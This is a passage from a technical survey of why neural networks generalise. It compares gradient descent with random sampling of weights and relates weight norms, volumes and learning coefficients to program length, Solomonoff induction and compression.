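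Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, which is much larger than usual. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and training stops improving it. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks for each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

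| Method | Weights drawn | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Evenly from −1 to 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | Evenly from −1 to 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | At a standard, smaller scale | 96.3% |

The scale makes no difference to guess and check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its classifications. A random function that fitted the 16 images would score about 50% on new ones. Random weights therefore account for most of the improvement over chance, but properly initialized SGD makes less than a quarter as many errors as guess and check.

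Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted the training images. Further training improved almost all of them and tended to move the decision boundary further from the examples, as the rival view would predict. Widening the networks improved SGD but left guess and check about the same, while deepening them hurt guess and check and either hurt SGD or didn't help it.

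### When guessing provably works

For some models, mathematicians can prove whether guess and check generalises. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a table of numbers from a limited set of weighted sums of its entries. The correct table has low rank, meaning all its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. The model represents the table as a product of matrices, one for each layer.

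As the layers get wider, guess and check gets worse, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. With very wide random layers, the entries of the product behave like independent random numbers, so knowing some of the sums doesn't help predict the rest. Adding layers has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so random draws already tend to produce simple tables, and in the limit guess and check generalises perfectly. Gradient descent from small starting weights generalises well in both cases. The theorem about width covers activation functions such as tanh, for which negating the input negates the output, but not ReLU.

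For ReLU networks, there is a favourable result. The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues about narrow teachers required every weight to come from a finite list of values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed that restriction. Suppose a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ closely approximates the true function, and we draw a random network of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fits $n$ examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which it is noticeably wrong is at most of the order of

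$$\frac{wdWD}{n}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs. If the small network is 10 units wide and 3 layers deep, and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep, $wdWD$ is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights.

Madhow and Wang also consider the case where some labels are wrong and the random network must still fit them. If the network is deep enough, its error is at most roughly $W$ times the share of wrong labels, where $W$ is the network's width. For a network 1,000 units wide, this bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong. The volume hypothesis can therefore be proved for some combinations of architecture and target and disproved for others.

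### Estimating the volumes with more data

Guess and check can't handle hundreds of examples, but methods from physics can estimate how much of the weight space gives each result. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated the weights as positions of particles and the training loss as energy. For each combination of training loss and test performance, they estimated the volume of weight settings, the logarithm of which physicists call entropy. At low training loss, the most common networks often generalised as well as those that SGD found, or better. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

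Pakman and colleagues suspected that this result differed from Peleg and Hein's because the training sets were larger. They tested intermediate sizes on all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Every network weight was either 1 or −1, so the volume of a region was the number of weight settings in it. They estimated these numbers with the Wang–Landau method, which flips a few weights at a time and accepts a change more readily if it leads to a combination of training and test accuracy that has come up less often. From the corrections needed to make all combinations come up equally often, they estimated how many weight settings produce each one.

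In the table, each cell gives the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit the training set, then the average accuracy after gradient descent on the full training set, with the gap in brackets:

| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 (30.2) | 66.6 / 83.2 (16.6) | 75.0 / 88.5 (13.5) |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 (25.7) | 70.5 / 78.8 (8.3) | 72.9 / 85.5 (12.6) |
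| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 (28.6) | 68.7 / 84.1 (15.4) | 77.1 / 89.0 (11.9) |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 (27.1) | 62.1 / 76.5 (14.4) | 67.3 / 76.4 (9.1) |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 (21.2) | 61.5 / 72.8 (11.3) | 65.6 / 71.0 (5.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 (27.8) | 62.0 / 77.5 (15.5) | 68.1 / 79.6 (11.5) |

The gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 in every case, although for the deeper network on MNIST it grew again after 300. With more data, the networks that fit also varied less in test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as data increase.

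Some of this narrowing is bound to happen as both accuracies rise towards 100%, and the ratio of the error rates didn't shrink consistently. With 30 MNIST examples, the base network's typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network. So it isn't clear that gradient descent's advantage would vanish with more data.

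A gap of at least five points remained in every case. These experiments are also far from ordinary practice. The largest network had about 152,000 weights, and the longest estimate took 645 hours. Gradient descent can't adjust weights restricted to two values, so the training method had to keep a real-valued copy of each weight.

The earlier results may differ because of network width as well as the number of examples, since the advantage Yang and colleagues found also depended on width. Even with 600 examples, Pakman and colleagues' base network had more than a hundred weights per training image, so their experiments don't show what happens when data are plentiful relative to the network's size.

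A third approach measures the volume of the low-loss region around individual solutions. Researchers can deliberately produce bad solutions by adding mislabelled examples to the training set. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) argues that differences in volume can explain why ordinary training never finds these "poisoned" solutions. The paper adds that the volume hypothesis compares solutions for the same data and makes no prediction about how volumes change as the dataset grows.

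### Simpler functions first

Gradient training passes through a series of functions, whereas guess and check draws each one independently. If training finds simple functions first and slows once one fits the data, the network may never reach the complicated alternatives.

*Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, reviews evidence that networks learn simpler patterns first. Refinetti and colleagues found in 2023 that networks first learn the differences between the average inputs of each class, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later more intricate statistics. Belrose and colleagues confirmed this on real data in 2024. Very early in training, language models' predictions mainly track how common each word is. Chang and Bergen found in 2025 that a part of the network that predicts each token from the one before it forms later, but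 still early in training.

A product of two weights shows one way this order can arise. Suppose a network must learn a component of strength $s$ as the product $ab$, starting with both weights close to zero. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$ and the gradient for $b$ to $a$, so at first neither weight moves much. Both then grow exponentially at a rate proportional to $s$, so a component ten times as strong emerges about ten times sooner. With many components, the loss alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops, and the rank of the solution rises by one at each drop. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that mathematicians have proved this stepwise pattern only for restricted cases, such as linear networks and some two-layer networks on particular data.

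Whether a network learns components one by one depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of the update across directions. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns the components one by one, but this version of Muon does not. The architecture is the same, so this form of simplicity bias must come from gradient descent.

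Networks may also learn simple patterns without preferring simplicity. *Position* raises the possibility that they learn whatever patterns occur most often, and that the common patterns in natural data happen to be simple. A dataset in which a complicated pattern was more common than a simple one could help distinguish the two explanations. The measures of simplicity also differ. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that learning slow variations before fast ones isn't equivalent to keeping the function's overall variation small, and neither measure is program length.

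Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, varied the amount of data instead of following one training run. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks with little data relied on simple but misleading cues. With more data, they switched to complex features once these saved more bits in describing the labels than they added in describing the function. An optimal version of minimum description length followed the same path. A Bayesian posterior with a simplicity prior would shift similarly, so this result is compatible with sampling. The stepwise order within a run, however, is a property of the training process.

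### Late generalisation

Some networks fit their training data almost perfectly but fail on new examples, then suddenly generalise after much more training. Researchers call this grokking. If training picked functions in proportion to their posterior probability, and the functions that generalise had most of that probability, these networks would usually generalise as soon as they fit the data.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a 2025 paper that builds on Yang and colleagues' work, examines this delay by measuring entropy. A liquid that cools too quickly becomes a glass because its molecules get stuck before they reach a more stable arrangement. Similarly, gradient training can reduce the loss so quickly that the weights get stuck in a region where the network memorises. On this account, the network generalises later because the weights slowly drift towards the much larger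 volume of settings that generalise.

This evidence bears on complexity only indirectly. The coding-theorem bound implies that a function that fills a large share of the weight space has a short description, so a network that moves to higher entropy might also move to a simpler function. But the entropy covers all the weight settings with the same training loss and test performance, and these settings may compute many different functions, so the entropy can rise without the network's own function getting simpler.

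### A trained network as a posterior sample

One argument for treating SGD as a sampler relies on the noise from small batches. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that with a constant step size, the weights approach a minimum and then bounce around it, and that with suitable settings this bouncing approximates the posterior near that minimum. SGD would sample from the whole posterior only if the noise were the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions, according to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017). Real gradient noise generally doesn't meet that condition. In *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2024), Vyas, Morwani and colleagues found that the noise hardly matters when training uses each example only once, as is common for large language models.

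The case for the approximation therefore rests on the experiments. For wide networks with plenty of data, a posterior sample is a good first guess at which functions training will find. But it greatly underestimates the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent on a few dozen examples, and overestimates their accuracy in the early stage of grokking. The function that training finds also depends on the scale of the starting weights and on the optimiser, neither of which appears in the posterior for a fixed prior over functions.

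Even a perfect posterior sample would differ from Solomonoff induction, which averages over explanations. After 0101, the first toy machine assigns probability 18/21 to the next digit being 0. A learner that drew one of the machine's three programs from the posterior would pick "0101, then ones" with probability 1/21, and would then predict a 1 with certainty. Averaging the forecasts of many such learners would recover the 18/21, but a single trained network corresponds to only one draw.

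## Proofs linking network weights to program length

Nobody can compute $K$, so the experiments described so far measured simplicity with compressors or short formulas. Proofs can refer to $K$ directly, and several recent ones connect neural networks with programs or other formal descriptions. Some concern how small a network's weights can be, and others how much of the weight space gives nearly the same outputs.

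### Small weights and short formulas

The easiest case is the discrete type of network mentioned earlier, which has two layers, inputs of 0 or 1, and first-layer weights of −1, 0 or 1. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) proves that these networks correspond to formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are lists of clauses joined by "or", such as "$x_1$ is on and $x_2$ is off, or $x_3$ is on".

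Each hidden unit represents one clause, with a weight of 1 for each input that must be on, −1 for each that must be off, and 0 for each that the clause ignores. For the clause "$x_1$ is on and $x_2$ is off", the unit computes $x_1 - x_2$, which is positive only when the clause is true. Other clauses need a fixed offset for this to work. The second layer checks whether any unit is active, and can reverse the answer.

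The first layer therefore has one nonzero weight for each mention of an input, three in the example. Each of these weights is 1 or −1, so the sum of their squares is also three. The smallest first-layer norm with which a network can compute a function is exactly the length of the function's shortest DNF formula, counted in mentions of inputs.

As Mingard shows, weight decay then multiplies a function's posterior probability by roughly $e^{-\lambda K_{\text{DNF}}}$, where $K_{\text{DNF}}$ is the length of the function's shortest formula and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. In one experiment with seven inputs, the network had to learn whether an odd number of a particular four were on. It found a fairly sparse solution without weight decay, but with weight decay it reached 100% test accuracy and represented the shortest formula, which has eight clauses. Weight decay didn't help with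 targets whose shortest formulas were very long.

This experiment sampled weights at random and didn't use gradients. *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs* (2022) studies gradient descent with infinitely small steps, for formulas that mention each input at most once. It proves that this training can't converge to solutions that merely memorise the examples, because those solutions don't meet the conditions for a minimum of the norm.

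As in the random networks described earlier, a simple function can still have a tiny share of the weight space. The shortest formula for testing whether exactly one of two inputs is on mentions inputs four times, however many other inputs the network has. But to be able to compute every function of $n$ inputs, the network needs a number of hidden units proportional to $2^n$, and each unit must be blank or hold a clause that doesn't make the output wrong. By Mingard's estimate, adding one irrelevant input roughly squares the function's already small probability under random weights.

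### Weight norm and program length

DNF formulas are a weak language for describing functions. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a similar result for looped transformers, which can run any program. They apply the same layers repeatedly, adding a new position to their working memory on each pass, until they signal that they have finished. The looping is needed because a program may take any number of steps, while an ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation on each input.

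Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$, up to a fixed maximum size. Let $\|\theta\|_p^p$ be the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to the power $p$. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to $p=2$. Let $W(f)$ be the smallest value of $\|\theta\|_p^p/\delta^p$ among the networks that compute $f$, and let $K(f)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes $f$. Then

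$$W(f)\cdot\frac{\log_2 K(f)}{K(f)} \;\longrightarrow\; 1$$

as $K(f)$ grows. When the shortest program is very long, $W(f)$ is therefore about the program's length divided by the logarithm of that length.

The proof first turns a network into a program. Each nonzero weight has absolute value at least $\delta$, so $\|\theta\|_p^p/\delta^p$ is at least the number of nonzero weights, $N$. After deleting the units that do nothing, we can list the position of each nonzero weight in about $\log_2 N$ bits, plus a few bits for its value. The list takes about $N \log_2 N$ bits, and a fixed program can simulate the network from it. A function that takes $K$ bits to describe therefore needs at least about $K/\log_2 K$ nonzero weights.

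The other half of the proof shows how to store a program in a network. At fixed precision, a weight's value holds only a few bits, but its position can hold more. A 4 × 4 grid with three nonzero entries has 560 possible patterns, enough to store 9 bits, or 3 per nonzero entry. In the much larger grid that Musat uses for a program of $n$ bits, each nonzero entry stores about $\log_2 n$ bits. The network also needs a row counter and a column counter to read one entry on each pass, and a fixed interpreter to run the program after the last entry is read.

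The two halves agree only for very long programs. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights. If every weight is −1, 0 or 1, Musat's construction needs about 160,000, even with the best grid size, because the counters take 11 weights per row. The construction also makes about 16 million passes to read the program before running it.

Finer precision makes the gap much larger. The stored entries have size $\delta$, but most of the counters' weights have size 1. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and $p$ is 2, one such weight adds as much to the norm as 10,000 stored entries. The formula then describes this construction only for programs far longer than anyone could write down.

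### What follows for weight decay

In the simplest case, training with weight decay means minimising the log loss plus a multiple $\lambda$ of the norm. Musat compares the resulting network with the function $f$ that minimises the log loss plus $K(f)$. This function has the highest posterior probability if each function's prior is proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$. The network that minimises the penalised loss may compute a different function, but the ratio of its log loss plus program length to the minimum approaches 1 as the task becomes more complex.

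The result requires $\lambda$ to be about $\log_2$ of that minimum, divided by $\delta^p$. Nobody knows the minimum in advance, but a rough guess is enough because its logarithm grows slowly, from about 20 for a million bits to about 23 for ten million.

The theorem is about the global optimum over all weight settings and network sizes. It doesn't imply that gradient training comes close to that optimum, and no algorithm can always find it. An algorithm that found the smallest norm for every string would estimate $K$ to within a constant factor, which leads to the same contradiction as computing $K$ exactly.

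Musat's result also selects one function, as minimum description length does, whereas Solomonoff induction averages over many. We might hope to recover the whole prior by drawing small weights at random, but Musat has a partial negative result. Suppose we draw every weight independently from the same distribution and make the network larger and larger. There are two cases:

- If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the probability that the norm stays below any fixed value goes to zero.
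- If the expected number stays finite, the network almost never produces any output. To do so, it needs a unit with both a nonzero weight coming in and a nonzero weight leading to the output, and a few nonzero weights scattered among very many positions rarely line up like this. With an expected 100 nonzero weights among a billion, the chance of any output is at most one in 50,000.

Musat leaves open whether networks in the first case might still produce a reasonable distribution over programs. A prior that falls exponentially with a function's smallest norm also doesn't work. Since $K/\log_2 K$ grows more slowly than $K$, there are too many functions at each norm for its total to be finite. So the theorem about smallest norms doesn't show that random weights approximate the Solomonoff prior, nor does it contradict the measured preference for simple functions in random networks that don't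 loop.

### Weight norm and circuit size

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates the weights of residual networks, which don't need to loop, to the size of Boolean circuits. A circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates that each act once, so its size is the number of operations it performs. A short program that runs for a million steps may need a circuit of about a million gates. Jacot therefore expects small circuits to be a poor substitute for short programs when the best program's running time is much greater than its length.

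In its simpler form, the measure in this result is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's size times how strongly the output depends on it. This differs from the sum of squares that weight decay uses. If the total is $R$, a rough calculation suggests that randomly deleting connections can reduce the network to about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ of them while changing the outputs by at most about $\varepsilon$. With $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 connections, however large the original network was. Jacot makes this argument rigorous with a more complicated version of $R$, so a network with a low value can be replaced by a fairly small circuit.

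In the other direction, Jacot shows how to build a network with a low value of $R$ from a small circuit. But converting a circuit into a network and back may square the number of gates, so if the smallest circuit has a thousand gates, minimising $R$ guarantees only a circuit with about a million gates. Both bounds also depend on how smooth the function is. Jacot suggests that the worst case may arise only for functions whose intermediate steps are highly irregular.

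The result concerns functions so hard to approximate that halving the error multiplies the required circuit size by more than four. Jacot proves that averaging such functions doesn't greatly increase the circuit size, so the set of those with small circuits is almost convex. This matters for training because gradient descent can't get stuck at a bad local minimum in a convex problem. For circuits in general, no known method of finding the smallest one is much better than brute force.

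Jacot hasn't proved that gradient training finds small circuits, though. The rigorous version of $R$ is hard to differentiate, and the simpler version is easy to differentiate but lacks the matching bounds.

### Training for a short description

We could also design a training objective that rewards short descriptions directly. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that suitable objectives exist for transformers. As the number of layers and the context length grow, the smallest combined length of a description of the model and a description of the data using that model comes within a constant of what the best program would achieve.

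Their proof puts the program in a series of learned tokens before the input and sets the remaining weights to interpret it. An $n$-bit program then takes $n$ bits plus a constant to encode. They also construct a differentiable objective with the same guarantee. It models the weights as draws from a few bell curves, so weights that cluster around a few values have short descriptions. All the layers share the same weights, so a program can run for longer without a longer description. If every layer had its own weights, the guarantee would get worse as layers were added.

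Shaw and colleagues tested this objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They compared training from random weights with training from a solution that they had compiled by hand:

| Starting weights | Objective | Description of model, bits | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log loss only | – | 100% | 56.4% |
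| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled solution scores much better on the new objective because its description is about 3,000 times shorter, but standard optimisers starting from random weights didn't find anything close to it. In a smaller test with a two-layer network, Shaw and colleagues traced the problem partly to the bell curves, which merged into one broad curve during training, although the better solution needed several narrow ones.

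The experiment shows why theorems about global optima can't establish what trained networks do. A short solution exists that generalises perfectly and scores better on the objective, but training ends at a different one. Parity is only one task, though, and transformers are known to struggle with it.

### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures how much of the weight space lies near the best solutions. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the share of the weight space, weighted by the prior, where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $V(\varepsilon)$ falls roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where the exponent $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient. It is unrelated to the strength of weight decay, which shares the symbol. A small $\lambda$ means many nearby weight settings are almost as good as the best.

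Here are three simple losses, with every weight drawn evenly between −1 and 1:

| Loss | Share with loss below 0.0001 | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1% | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 0.008% | 1 |
| $(w_1 w_2)^2$ | 5.6% | 1/2 |

In the second case both weights must be close to zero, while in the third only one needs to be. When every weight has its own effect on the loss, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. In neural networks, many changes to the weights barely affect the outputs, so $\lambda$ can be much smaller. Researchers call this property degeneracy.

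The learning coefficient determines how much a Bayesian learner pays for not knowing the best weights. Let $Z_n$ be the probability that the learner gives to $n$ examples, averaged over its prior on weights. Under Watanabe's conditions, which include independent examples,

$$-\ln Z_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + O(1)$$

Here $w_0$ is a best weight setting, $L_n(w_0)$ is its average log loss on the examples, and $m$ is a whole number that corrects for cases like the third one in the table, where it is 2. The term $O(1)$ is an error that stays bounded with high probability. With $n$ examples, one can detect differences in loss as small as about $1/n$, so the share of the weight space that remains plausible is about $n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this share gives the $\lambda \ln n$ term, which grows by about $\lambda$ bits each time the data doubles.

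### A Solomonoff-style bound for networks

Watanabe's formula applies only when all the examples come from one source, so it doesn't cover a network that trains on outdoor photographs and then classifies indoor ones. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) adapts the dominance argument for Solomonoff induction to derive a bound that allows for changes in the source.

Pick any weight setting $w^*$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $C$ be minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the weight space whose log-probabilities stay within $\varepsilon$ bits of those of $w^*$ on every possible input. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over weights then satisfies, for $N$ examples,

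$$\text{total expected log loss} \;\le\; \text{expected log loss of } w^* + C + N\varepsilon$$

The proof discards every weight setting outside this region. The remaining settings together have a prior probability of $2^{-C}$, and each loses at most $\varepsilon$ bits more than $w^*$ per example. If the region takes up $2^{-1000}$ of the weight space and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than $w^*$ over 100,000 examples.

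The bound has the same form as the one for Solomonoff induction, except that $C$ measures volume instead of program length. This volume is defined more strictly than the one in the learning coefficient, which requires the loss to be low only on average over the training distribution. Nobody has shown that, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $C$ grows at the rate given by the learning coefficient.

Bushnaq states two conjectures that would connect $C$ with program length. The first is that a universal machine with enough time and memory does nearly as well as the network, apart from the bits needed to describe the architecture. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, and it resembles the coding-theorem bound for random networks. The second is that the network does nearly as well as any short program that fits the machine's limits. This would provide the lower bound that is missing for random networks,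 but Bushnaq expects it to be false for many architectures.

The second conjecture is harder to prove because the weights that a program doesn't need generally affect the network's output unless something blocks them. By contrast, on a universal machine, any bits after the end of a short program have no effect, which is why short programs get so much of the prior. Bushnaq tried to prove the conjecture for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but kept getting a multiple of the program's length rather than the length itself. If the multiple were 2, a 1,000-bit program would have a prior of about $2^{-2000}$ instead of $2^{-1000}$.

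### The learning coefficient inside the Solomonoff prior

In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove a bound similar to the first conjecture. They consider any computable Bayesian model whose probabilities vary smoothly with its weights and never get too close to zero. For each such model, they build a machine that, when fed random bits, produces the data with probability nearly $Z_n$.

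The machine chooses its weights gradually. It starts with the whole weight space, repeatedly picks a smaller cell inside the current one with the probability that the prior gives it, and generates each example using the weights at the centre of the current cell. The cells shrink fast enough that the error in the log-probability of the $t$-th example is at most $1/t^2$. These errors add up to less than 1.65 nats, or about 2.4 bits, however many examples there are. The same machine therefore works for every $n$. If each $n$ needed a different machine, the length of the machine's description could grow with the data.

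By dominance, the total log loss of $M$ exceeds $-\log_2 Z_n$ by at most the length of the machine's code plus those 2.4 bits. Under Watanabe's conditions, this gives

$$-\ln M(X^n) \;\le\; nL_n(w_0) + \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + O(1)$$

where $X^n$ is the data. The description of the model goes into the constant, and the learning coefficient multiplies $\ln n$. Troiani and Murfet treat these as two notions of simplicity, and a model can be simple in one sense and not the other. If a model's code contains a million random bits but its weights barely matter, its learning coefficient is close to zero and its description is very long.

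The bound is also one-sided, since $M$ may do far better than the model. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/3, and a model has one weight for the unknown bias. The learning coefficient is 1/2, so the model's extra loss grows by half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles. The extra loss of $M$ stays below a constant because a short program can specify 1/3. If the bias were a number with a million patternless digits, the learning coefficient would still be 1/2, but the shortest program for the source would be millions of bits long. The learning coefficient therefore can't be used as a measure of program length without a further theorem connecting the two.

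## Networks trained on random programs, and language models as general predictors

A network that predicts sequences can learn even after training. Its weights stay fixed, but its forecast of the next symbol depends on all the symbols it has read so far. Researchers call this in-context learning. If these forecasts matched those of $M$, a single network would average over explanations as Solomonoff induction does, even though it computes only one function. The most direct way to aim for this is to train the network on the outputs of random programs.

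### Learning the mixture from samples

Calculating a forecast of $M$ would require finding every program that fits the data, but we can draw a sample by running just one random program. Limits on the program's length, running time and output keep the work finite.

The first toy machine shows why samples are enough. If we feed it 512,000 random inputs, about 21,000 of the outputs begin with 0101, and about 18,000 of those continue with a 0. A network gives the same forecast every time it reads 0101, so it minimises its average log loss by giving a 0 the probability 18/21, which is the toy machine's own forecast. The training data contain only outputs, but the forecast still favours short programs because they occur more often in random inputs. The 5-bit program for alternation occurs 16 times as often as the competing 9-bit program.

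Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Universal Predictors* that the forecasts of a network trained this way converge on those of the limited mixture, given unlimited samples, a network that can represent the mixture, and a training method that finds the right weights. As the limits on the programs rise, these forecasts approach those of the normalised $M$. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions about the network and its training unrealistic, so they also ran experiments.

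Their programs used seven instructions, which moved along a row of memory cells, changed the value in a cell, looped, or printed a symbol. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. They trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. One of these was the LSTM, a widely used design. Each network came in three sizes and trained on 64 million sequences from one of three sources:

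- **Context trees.** The next digit depends on a varying number of earlier digits. Context-tree weighting gives the best possible forecasts for this source.
- **Algorithmic tasks.** There were fifteen, including reversing a string and adding binary numbers.
- **Random programs.** These ran on the machine just described.

On context trees, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM had about the same regret as context-tree weighting. This is good evidence that a network can learn to forecast like a Bayesian mixture, because we know the correct mixture for context trees. On the algorithmic tasks, the largest transformer did best.

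Nobody can compute the best possible forecasts for the output of random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared each network's loss with an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. To calculate the limit, they took the program behind each sequence, removed instructions that did nothing, and counted $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits, for each instruction left. A program of 20 instructions gives a limit of about 56 bits for its whole output. Every network's average loss was below this limit, and larger networks had lower losses. However, the limit is loose because it counts only one program for each output, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal.

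Transfer to other sources was modest. Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, while LSTMs transferred best to context trees. One reason may be that most random programs do very little. Only about 0.02% produced an irregular pattern, and Grau-Moya and colleagues raised this share to 2.5% by changing the probabilities of the instructions. The mixture stays universal after this change, for the same reason that a biased coin gives the same set of priors as a fair one.

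### What the samples don't determine

The number of samples limits what a network can learn from them. There are about 40 million possible sequences of nine instructions, so each will appear at the start of one or two of the 64 million random programs on average. A particular sequence of ten instructions probably won't appear. For most longer programs, the network's predictions must therefore come from what it learned about other programs.

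Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the no-free-lunch argument applies here too. Even samples from the exact Solomonoff prior would be consistent with any behaviour on inputs the network hasn't seen, so when such a network does well on new inputs, part of its success must come from a bias it had before training.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained all the networks on sequences of up to 256 symbols, then tested them on sequences of 1,024. The transformers' forecasts deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, often to ten times the regret of the other networks, while the LSTMs' forecasts deteriorated least. The training data were the same, so the difference must come from the architectures.

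### Letting a second network choose the programs

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) replaced random sampling with a network that learns which programs to write. This generator writes programs in a similar small language, a universal machine runs them, and a second network, the learner, trains to predict the bytes they print. Both networks start from random weights and train on no natural data.

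To reward the generator for useful programs, Cowsik and colleagues compare the gradient from a program's output with the direction in which the learner's weights have moved during the latter half of training so far. Programs score highly when their outputs extend what the learner has been learning. An output that the learner already predicts well gives almost no gradient, and random bytes should give a gradient unrelated to the recent movement. Cowsik and colleagues had first considered rewarding outputs that the learner predicted badly, but a program can score well on that measure by printing random bytes. A penalty also keeps the generator fairly close to a prior that favours short programs.

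Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on natural data. As they spent more computation $C$ on self-play, the loss on each kind of data fell roughly as $E + AC^{-b}$, where $E$ is a floor. The exponent $b$ measures how fast the loss approaches that floor:

| Data | $b$ for self-play | $b$ in published work that trains on such data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, two encodings | 0.066 and 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
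| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

With an exponent of 0.123, ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Similar exponents don't mean equally good predictions, because self-play can't supply English vocabulary or facts about the world and so has a higher floor. Cowsik and colleagues used the losses on web text and DNA to choose training settings, although they computed no gradients from natural data. All the networks had fewer than 25 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

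The learner also acquired some general skills. Given enough examples in its input, it could reverse strings and look up paired items with almost 100% accuracy. When adding two bytes, it began to get the four low-order bits correct after about four examples and the four high-order bits after about eight. When Cowsik and colleagues started ordinary training from a self-play network, it needed 320 million tokens of environmental sound instead of 496 million, and 421 million tokens of photographs instead of 588 million. These figures don't count the self-play training, and the difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of ordinary training.

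Cowsik and colleagues compared self-play with sampling programs from a fixed prior that favours short ones. With the fixed prior, losses fell much more slowly and the learners showed little in-context learning. None of 164 million programs drawn from this prior printed a Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence, whereas the self-play generator had found all four by round 512.

Of the two, the fixed prior is closer to Solomonoff's, but it produced worse training data. This is consistent with the theorems about $M$, which allow a large constant loss on anything that takes a long program to describe. Text and photographs presumably need very long programs on this machine, so random samples rarely contain anything like them. A more specialised source can be better still for the data it suits. Sequences from random grammars, which build nested phrases, gave better results than self-play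 on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

### Why prediction is compression

Language models train on human-written text, not on the outputs of random programs. Arguments for treating them as general predictors usually start from the equivalence between log loss and compressed length.

Arithmetic coding turns any forecaster into a compressor. We start with the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it in proportion to the forecast probabilities for the first symbol. We keep the part for the symbol that occurs, divide it according to the next forecast, and continue to the end of the sequence. The width of the final interval is the probability the forecaster gave the whole sequence. Any binary fraction that picks out this interval identifies the sequence, and the shortest takes at most two bits more than the forecaster's total log loss. To decode it, we run the same forecaster and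 follow the fraction through the same divisions. A model with a loss of 1 bit per character therefore compresses a million characters to about 125 kilobytes, and any training step that lowers the loss on a text also shortens its code.

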